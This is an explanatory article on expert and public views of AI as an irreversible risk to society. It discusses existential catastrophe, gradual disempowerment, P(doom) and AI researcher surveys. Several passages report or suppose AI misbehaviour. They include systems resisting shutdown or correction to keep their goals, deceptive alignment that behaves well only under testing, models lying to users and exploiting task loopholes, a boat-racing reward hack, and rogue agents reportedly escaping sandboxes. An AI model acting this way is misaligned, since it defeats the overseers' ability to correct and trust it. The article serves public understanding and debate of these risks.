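# Expert and public opinion on AI as an irreversible risk to society

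## What an irreversible AI risk is, and where the image of the box comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, from translating a letter to proving a theorem. Some people, including some who build these systems, fear that advanced AI could harm society in a way that nobody could undo. Others expect the harm to stay small, or expect people to notice and correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, found that expert opinion on how likely people are to lose control of AI "varies greatly". Readers can compare these opinions only if they know which harm each person has in mind and whether society could repair it.

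### Harm that society can repair, and harm that it cannot

A harm is irreversible if society cannot afterwards return to its earlier condition or correct the mistake. This is separate from how large the harm is. If a cyberattack by AI agents shut a country's hospitals for a month, patients would die, and the loss to them and their families would be permanent, but the hospitals would reopen and the country could learn from what happened.

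In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguished "endurable" from "terminal" risks. People recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with the damage, while a terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them for good. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons and a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable. Both would be horrible and could be terminal for the peoples they target, but humanity as a whole could eventually recover.

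Extinction is the clearest case of irreversible harm, since nobody remains to repair anything. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later human history. A reader who gives less weight to people not yet born may reject that ranking and still accept that only the war that kills 99% leaves anyone to rebuild.

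An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Besides extinction, Bostrom's 2013 paper lists three cases: humanity never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape but then permanently ruins its prospects. The loss must also be drastic. A burnt Picasso painting can't be recovered, but Bostrom's chart of risks puts it among harms that people would barely notice.

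Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control over their future for good. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder, "relative" version, people stay well off, perhaps on dividends or a state income, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and the share of output that goes to human labour falls towards zero. In the harsher, "absolute" version, people struggle to afford land, energy and other basic needs even though the economy appears rich. Relative disempowerment complicates the measurement of opinion, because a person could live through it in comfort and never think of it as a catastrophe. The paper still counts it as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never drop.

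Lasting political or social change that nobody can correct has the widest range of severity. Dictators die and regimes fall, which is why even very bad governments have so far been a repairable harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how advanced AI could help a regime entrench its values and last for an extremely long time, above all a world government with no rival states. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in more narrowly, as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and presents a mathematical model in which people and AI systems learn from one another. The tipping point comes where (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ equals 1, where N is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how far humans and AI trust each other. In simulations, the group's belief moved towards the truth when this value was 0.9, but the group settled on a falsehood in all 15 runs when it was 1.1.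 This idealised model is useful for defining lock-in precisely, but it doesn't estimate how likely real lock-in is.

Loss of control, a common phrase in this debate, is one possible route to these outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Harm is repairable in the first case and irreversible in the second, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on this difference. It adds that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, because some would leave humanity alive but marginalized indefinitely. An expert who thinks loss of control is likely is therefore not necessarily predicting irreversible harm, let alone extinction.

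### From Hesiod's jar to Pandora's box

In *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all*, the newspaper columnist Pam Frampton (2026) compared AI to Pandora's box, as some officials have. In Frampton's telling, Zeus gives Pandora a box and orders her never to open it, but she opens it out of curiosity. The oldest surviving version of the story does not include the box, the order or the curiosity.

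In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC, Prometheus steals fire for humankind. Zeus takes revenge by having the gods make a woman, Pandora, and sending her as a gift to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus. Prometheus has warned his brother never to accept a gift from Zeus, which is the only warning in the poem, but Epimetheus accepts her and realizes his mistake only afterwards. Pandora then opens a great jar that nobody has told her anything about, and plagues scatter across a world that had known no sickness or hard toil.

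*Can interpretations of the Pandora myth tell us something about ourselves?* (Oxford University Press, 2021), a classicist's commentary, explains that Hesiod's word is *pithos*, a storage jar five or six feet tall, which Pandora could not have carried. His verb for what she does could mean that she devised the harm or merely that she brought it about, so later readers can only guess at her motive. The jar became a box in 1508, when the Dutch scholar Erasmus retold the story in Latin and wrote *pyxis*, "box". The Spectator (1956) suggested that Erasmus had confused the jar with the deadly casket that Psyche opens in *The Golden Ass*, a Roman novel.

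Only Hope remains in Pandora's jar when the lid goes back on, and scholars have never agreed on why. The jar had kept evils away from people, so Hope's staying inside should mean that humanity is without hope, yet many readers find it comforting. Oxford University Press points to a rival fable in which the jar holds blessings, which fly off to the gods when a person opens it, leaving only Hope with humankind. Hope makes better sense in that jar, and Hesiod seems to have mixed the two stories. *Why Does Hope Remain Inside Pandora's Jar?*, a conference abstract, lists other interpretations, including Fraser's view that Hesiod was ambiguous on purpose.

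### Unknown contents and a lid that will not close

People who compare AI to Pandora's box usually claim both that nobody knows what is inside and that nobody can close the lid again. In Hesiod, Pandora does close the lid, but only after the plagues have escaped. A more exact version of the second claim is that closing the lid afterward would not help.

Neither claim implies the other. Someone may think that nobody can predict what AI will do to schools or jobs, but that governments and companies can withdraw a product that turns out badly, much as regulators withdraw a drug. In terms of the box, that person doesn't know what is inside but thinks the lid can be closed again. Kulveit and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They explain step by step how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and they call the result "effectively irreversible". The distinction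 matters when reading polls, because a respondent who calls AI unpredictable hasn't said whether its effects would last.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) takes up a different image, from a book on war and technology by the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people then decide whether to walk through it. Pandora's one decision releases the harm at once, whereas Roland's door involves a decision to invent and a later one to adopt. A person can therefore agree that no one will ever un-invent AI and still believe that people can refuse some of its uses.

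The term "black box" is easily confused with "Pandora's box" but has a different meaning. Engineers use it for a system whose inputs and outputs they can see but whose inner workings they cannot, and many modern AI models fit that description. This opacity may be a reason to think that the contents of Pandora's box are unknown, but it does not make harm irreversible. An opaque system may do no harm before someone switches it off, and people could do permanent damage with a system they understand perfectly.

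### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* offers a more careful image than the box. It compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible invention. A ball cannot be put back once it is drawn: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mildly harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

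To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom changes one fact about the twentieth century. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would leak or scientists elsewhere would rediscover it, and sooner or later someone would use it. Everybody in this scenario knows exactly what the invention does, and the danger comes entirely from being unable to take the knowledge back.

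The hypothesis of the title is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More fully, Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, policing of dangerous acts is weak, global governance is weak, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity might recover from either, so a black ball in this sense would not necessarily cause an existential catastrophe, for which Bostrom states a stricter version of the hypothesis.

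Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. An optimist can point out how many white balls have come out of the same urn. "We cannot un-invent it" is a weak claim on its own, because it holds for white balls too. Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball. No one has un-invented them, but when he wrote, only nine states had them and nobody had used one in war since 1945.

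### P(doom), and two ways to average it

Many people in this debate state their view as a single number, P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand, partly a joke, among AI researchers and their online circles, and spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. The number expresses a degree of belief, since there are no past cases from which to compute it. Such a belief depends on what people know at the time, as an example in Bostrom's 2002 paper shows. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but given what people knew then, the test still carried a risk.

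Two people who state the same P(doom) may mean different things by it. They may disagree on whether "doom" includes a future in which humans lose power but live comfortably, and they may be thinking of the next ten years, the next century or all of time. Many people also give a probability that depends on a condition they don't state. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) this century, a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if someone does, and no chance otherwise. That person can honestly answer 20%, which is the risk if superintelligence is built, or 10%, which is the overall risk (half of 20%).

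The median and mean of a group's answers can differ widely. Take five invented answers: 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by five, is 20%, although nobody gave an answer near that. If the most worried person drops from 80% to 30%, the mean halves to 10% but the median stays at 5%. Answers about AI risk often have this shape, with many low numbers and a few very high ones, so one headline can report 5% and another 20% from the same group without either being wrong. The median is the better guide to what a typical member thinks. The mean is what someone would believe after giving all five people equal weight, so it also reflects how high the worried minority's answers are.

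The source of such numbers matters as much as the method of averaging them. A survey of researchers measures what those who chose to reply believed at the time. A forecasting panel measures the estimates of a recruited group whose members have had time to study the question and, often, to argue about it. A public poll measures how a sample meant to resemble a whole population answers one fixed wording, whether or not respondents had thought about the subject before.

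As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has helped prove some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so it is helping to build its successors.

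## Arguments about whether the harm could be undone

People who think advanced AI could do permanent harm usually give one of four reasons. First, a system that resists correction might leave people no second chance. Second, developers cannot recall a model once they have published it. Third, competition keeps any one company or country from stopping alone. Fourth, people might hand over control so gradually that they can no longer take it back when they want to. A person can accept any one of these reasons without the others, and only the first depends on an AI system working against people.

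### No second attempt

Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from failures. After boilers burst and bridges fell, engineers designed better ones. This method stops working if a system that fails can prevent anyone from fixing it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the hardest problems of alignment, meaning getting a system to do what its developers intend, may appear only when AI is so capable that people cannot recover from getting them wrong. A modern model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, called weights. Nobody can read the weights to find out why a model made a choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Meanwhile, models are getting better at pursuing goals through long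 tasks. A long-standing argument in this literature is that a system with almost any goal will do worse at it if people switch the system off or change the goal, so a good enough planner has a reason to prevent both. If it succeeds, nobody can correct the original fault. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users could still trick the models of 2025 into producing forbidden outputs, and the models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users.

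Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that the first serious failure would come from a system already able to do permanent damage. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power. They argue that because organisations give a system power in steps, its failures should come early, while the damage is still small.

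That answer works well for a system that misunderstands its orders, but less well for one that behaves well only while it is being tested, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside the system and use other AI systems to detect deception. They can also limit the damage with ordinary safeguards, such as giving each program only the access its task requires, or adding circuit breakers that halt it automatically. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes that such control is enough without alignment. Much depends on whether good behaviour at low stakes predicts good behaviour at high stakes. It mostly does for a self-driving car, but nobody knows how well it does for a system that can tell when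 it is being tested.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it at any time. Once the company publishes the weights, or a thief leaks them, anyone can copy the model to a private machine, and the company cannot get the copies back. This argument does not depend on predictions about what AI will become, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not contest it.

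Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a permanent release need not cause permanent harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they use the example of software that finds security holes. For years, such tools have searched code at a scale no human can match, and anyone, including criminals, can download them. But defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and the tools became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan expect something similar with AI. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so they argue that mail filters do more good than restrictions on the model. A bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill whichever model gives the advice, so they favour screening orders for synthetic DNA.

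Kapoor and Narayanan also think that secrecy gains little time, because public models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. A dangerous ability in a private model will therefore probably appear within months in a public one, which nobody can withdraw. They conclude that defenders should use those months well, but they don't promise that this will go smoothly. Attackers can take up new tools faster than organisations, which adopt them slowly. When computer worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

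However, those shopping sites came back. How widely this reply applies depends on the worst an attacker can do before the defence catches up. No government can vaccinate a population overnight against a new pathogen, whereas a hospital can restore its records from a backup.

### Why nobody stops alone

Competition could prevent people from avoiding a permanent harm that they all see coming, even though it does not itself make any harm permanent. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before some third party caught up. A company that expects rivals to catch up has little reason to stop first, even if its managers are frightened.

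Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are old and that regulators know how to end them. The American steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries all went through one. Each race continued while companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, and stopped when the law made the companies pay. Sometimes the market helps too, as with self-driving cars, where Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote, while the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. For races between countries, they think the right comparison is with nuclear power. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe reactors, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it.

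This reply has a large gap, which it acknowledges, because it leaves out military AI. An army that fears falling behind is one of the clearest examples of a party that cannot stop alone. The reactor comparison also assumes that an AI accident would stay local, which people who fear loss of control deny.

Scher and colleagues also think a halt is possible despite competition, and their paper includes a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors could check this because the most advanced training needs thousands of specialised chips that few factories make. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a regime would be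 brittle because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year and a single leak could undo it.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist and that some advances in AI could make monitoring unworkable. If that happened, then even before any disaster the world could permanently lose the ability to halt AI development.

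### Handing over control by degrees

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects expert statements and identifies two accounts of how people could permanently lose control. In one, a system that had seemed cooperative suddenly takes over. In the other, AI gradually replaces people in the economy, politics and social life, which requires no hostile act.

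The gradual story starts with competition between firms. A firm that has a person approve every decision is slower than one that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that such approval tends to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less safe rival. After some years without practice, the staff can no longer do the work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this enfeeblement. The last step, which matters most to Kulveit and colleagues in their account of disempowerment, is that governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Governments depend on citizens' work and taxes, and would depend on them less if AI supplied the work. Any firm or ministry could reverse its own decision, but one that did so alone would fall behind, and the public would have lost much of the bargaining power it needed to make them all reverse together.

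Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. More and more jobs would consist of specifying what AI systems should do and checking that they did it. They think the market would encourage this shift, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. They take the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy very seriously, more so than an AI takeover, but think such damage is unlikely to be existential.

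This is the least supported of their four replies. Markets punish mistakes that buyers notice. Their own essay describes how this failed with social media, where researchers still cannot agree which harms the products caused, companies neglected safety, and regulators were slow. A gradual loss of human influence would resemble social media much more than a car crash, because no single event would reveal it and no injured customer would sue.

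### AI as a normal technology

These replies rest on a general view of how technology changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that "normal" had never meant something mundane like a toothbrush.

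The view separates four stages that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals adopt the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first. The gains from electric motors did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign the whole factory floor to benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

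AI is adopted even more slowly where mistakes do serious harm. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' own judgment. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could learn only as fast as they could safely put cars on roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra says such delays arise because developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from and because people may not want to be test subjects. If the same holds for advanced AI, society will have years to notice and correct mistakes.

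Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people using AI gain power too. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but want to prevent those capabilities from being converted into unchecked power. They make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

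Finally, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement made today would settle it. They think misalignment resembles the asteroid, and that research may show the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project objects to labelling risks speculative and then giving them low priority. The comparison is also awkward because astronomers could settle their question with a telescope, whereas the question about AI might be settled by the catastrophe itself.

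*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay skeptical of current models, objects more sharply to the claim about slow spread, calling slow diffusion an excuse. Drawing on the researcher Steven Byrnes, it argues that skilled immigrants join an economy almost at once, so an AI system that could do what they do would too, and it could read a company's entire message archive in minutes. Low use so far would then show only that models still lack some abilities. If so, slow spread would stop offering protection at about the time AI became capable enough to be dangerous.

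*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, concedes a point that many of their readers miss, that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate and a person can accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson called the original essay one of the wisest pieces he had seen on AI and agreed about jobs, but was much more worried about cyberattacks and bioweapons. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and law firms does not protect against someone who wants to use it to cause harm.

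### LeCun and the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and used to lead AI research at Meta, said in a podcast that The Decoder reported on that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate traits. He argued that people confuse them because humans happen to have both. On his account, evolution gave a drive to dominate to species that live in hierarchies, such as chimpanzees and wolves, but not to orangutans, which are clever but not social. He also argued that politicians often employ staff who are smarter than they are, and the staff do not seize power. Because AI systems have no such evolutionary past, he argued, they could become far more intelligent than people and still take orders.

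LeCun has not softened his position. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him for Fortune after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, summarised his explanation that the sandboxes, the closed environments where developers run programs they do not yet trust, had leaked.

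LeCun is right that intelligence does not imply ambition, but the argument that an AI system would resist shutdown doesn't depend on ambition. It depends on the system having a goal and being able to foresee that it will miss the goal if someone switches it off. LeCun defines intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, which is most of what the argument requires. Training can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for and that evolution had no part in. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing program that learned to circle one spot indefinitely, scoring points on the same targets, instead of finishing the race. LeCun has to show that engineers can build powerful planners that reliably accept correction. They may well be able to, but the example of orangutans is not evidence that they can.

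The argument also leaves out what people might do. A dictator with a strong drive to dominate could use a perfectly obedient AI system to stay in power, and people could gradually hand control to AI systems without anyone being ambitious.

At a press conference in Seoul on October 12, LeCun also argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system can appear suddenly and take over, and that with proper standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. 박 (2026) reported his remarks in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The jet comparison is strange because aviation became safe largely through investigators studying crashes and manufacturers fixing what had gone wrong, and the people who fear AI most expect no chance to learn from a failure and correct it.

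### What waiting costs

Delay can do irreversible harm too. If advanced AI would cure diseases, it could have saved the people who die of them during a pause. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo benefits. They also list costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the American lead, and some new ways authoritarian rule could arise.

Society could still build the technology later, so these deaths would not be irreversible harm to society as a whole. A pause would become irreversible for society if it never ended, or if governments never gave up the powers they took to enforce it. Kapoor and Narayanan fear something like the second outcome, a permanent expansion of government control over what people may build and publish.

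About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would end all death on the day it arrived. About 0.7% of the people alive would then die because of a year's delay. If the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, it would still save more of them than it killed, in expectation and without counting anyone not yet born. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of more than 0.07 points would be enough. The deaths from delay are therefore a serious objection to a pause for someone who puts the risk of extinction near zero or thinks a pause would not reduce it, but a weak one for someone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks a year of work could remove a good part of it.

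The number of lives at stake is also uncertain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the objection that clinical trials, which take years, hold up new medicines more than drug discovery does. They agree that trials are a bottleneck and want to speed them up. As long as trials remain slow, a year's pause in AI development may delay cures by much less than a year. Optimists who argue that society absorbs AI too slowly for it to do sudden harm therefore cannot easily argue that a short pause would lead to many deaths, since the same slowness would delay AI's benefits anyway.

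The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even a limited or temporary slowdown could make a significant difference. But it concedes that the kinds of slowdown governments can actually bring about could do more harm than good, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 has changed

The premise most in doubt is that AI is far from improving itself. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds even better AI. It conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if they got there. AI now helps to build its own successors. By July 2026 Narayanan was describing the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement,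 arrives. In November Kapoor and colleagues founded a research organisation whose work will include measuring how close self-improvement is. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

LeCun's low opinion of current systems has also become harder to defend. Early in 2026 he said that superintelligence might not come in his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). In April he said that language models fool people into thinking they are smart because they handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). By October he was saying in Seoul that AI only replays knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software. That exception is important because AI research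 consists largely of mathematics and software. The Riemann hypothesis was proved a month later.

AI has also advanced faster than many people planned for. Amadori and colleagues cited measurements by the evaluation group METR in which AI systems could complete 15-minute tasks on their own in February 2025. Less than two years later, agents often complete day-long tasks. This makes it harder to count on having decades to adapt.

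Other premises have held up. Institutions still change slowly, and a mathematical proof does not change how a hospital is run. In 2026, Thompson found that the American economy had average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor always allowed for rapid progress in the laboratory, and said in advance that a breakthrough should not count against their view. Their position is consistent, but it means that evidence about capability can hardly count against it, so it has to be tested by evidence about adoption and control. LeCun's distinction between intelligence and ambition also holds, since getting better at mathematics does not in itself make an AI more domineering.

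The progress supports the pessimists' expectation that very capable systems will come soon, but it does not show that such a system would resist correction, or that it would succeed if it did.

### A worked example

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. They found that if a step is irreversible and better information may arrive later, waiting has extra value, even for someone who does not mind risk. The same reasoning applies to AI.

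Suppose that launching a system gains 100 if it is safe, which has a 95% chance, and loses 1,000 if it is not. Launching now is worth 95 − 50 = 45 on average. Waiting a year cuts the gain to 90. If the owners learn during that year whether the system is dangerous, they launch only when it is safe, and waiting is worth 95% of 90, or 85.5. If they learn nothing, they face the same risk for a smaller gain, and waiting is worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5. Now suppose that people can repair the harm, which reduces the loss to 100. Launching now is then worth 95 − 5 = 90.

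| Choice | Harm is permanent (loses 1,000) | Harm is repairable (costs 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 45 | 90 |
| Wait, and learn whether it is safe | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 35.5 | 80.5 |

If the harm is permanent, waiting a year is by far the best choice when the owners learn something from it, but the worst when they don't. A 19% chance of learning the truth is enough to make waiting as good as launching. If the harm is repairable, launching now is better even if the owners would learn everything by waiting, because they can find out by launching and pay for the damage.

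People in this debate disagree about which numbers to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most harms to be repairable. LeCun would put the chance of disaster close to zero, and if it is below about 1%, launching now is better than waiting even when the harm is permanent. Scher and colleagues would set the loss far above 1,000. If the loss is above 1,900, launching now has negative value, so owners who could learn nothing by waiting should not launch at all.

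Scher and colleagues also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what people would learn during a delay. Scher and colleagues want to use the time for alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor think people learn what a technology does mainly by using it, so a year without releases might teach little. They would also object that the example has a single all-or-nothing launch, whereas companies release AI in many small steps and can learn from each one. Scher and colleagues agree that people can learn from the early steps, but they fear that those steps won't prepare anyone for a later one, to a system that people can no longer correct.

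## Surveys of AI researchers

Most AI researchers have never said publicly whether they think AI could do permanent harm, so evidence about their views comes mainly from surveys. Two of the largest produced figures that seem to conflict, though both are correct. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, asked published researchers for probabilities, and the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more. In 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and only about 3% named existential risk. The figures differ because of who replied and exactly what they were asked.

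### Four waves since 2016

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, always inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so a change in the answers is unlikely to be due to the wording. The journal paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) compares the first three waves.

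| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of being able to beat people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

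The 5% figure has not changed, as *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) already noted. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and researchers moved their estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task 13 years earlier. Yet the mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

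The 2023 answers are by now a historical record, since respondents gave them three years ago and AI has advanced quickly in the meantime.

AI Impacts has since published the 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rest of the title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the expected dates moved closer again. The 2023 wave is still the largest of the four, and critics have mostly argued about that one.

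Researchers' views appear to have shifted since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. In 2023, AI Impacts asked which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The two questions differ too much to compare the percentages directly, but a majority for slowing down would have been surprising in 2023.

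### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, first version) reports a survey of people who had published in 2022 in one leading journal or at any of five conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Before the main survey, they tested payment on a tenth of the list, offering $50 to half of that group and nothing to the other half. The half offered payment replied much more often, so the team offered $50 to everyone. After an advance notice, an invitation and several reminders, 2,778 people had replied, or 15% of the working addresses.

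The survey took a median of 16 minutes. To keep it that short, the team put most questions to only some respondents, chosen at random. To test for wording effects, they also gave different versions of a question to different random groups, so any difference in answers too large for sampling error has to come from the wording.

Every respondent saw one question about the long run. It asked them to assume that AI will at some point reach a level at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

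Almost every respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual definition of an existential catastrophe. The first question named "future AI advances" as the cause, the second named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

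| What respondents put a probability on | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming AI beats people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

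The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the long-run question, one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave higher answers to the question about control than to the one above it. Their answers should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could end humanity. Perhaps a catastrophe is easier to believe in when the question describes how it would happen. The first row has the lowest mean, even though its question assumes that superhuman machines exist, which should if anything raise the risk. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, whereas for the extinction questions they gave a single number.

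So the exact figures are uncertain, but none of the four wordings produced a typical answer near zero or anywhere near 50%.

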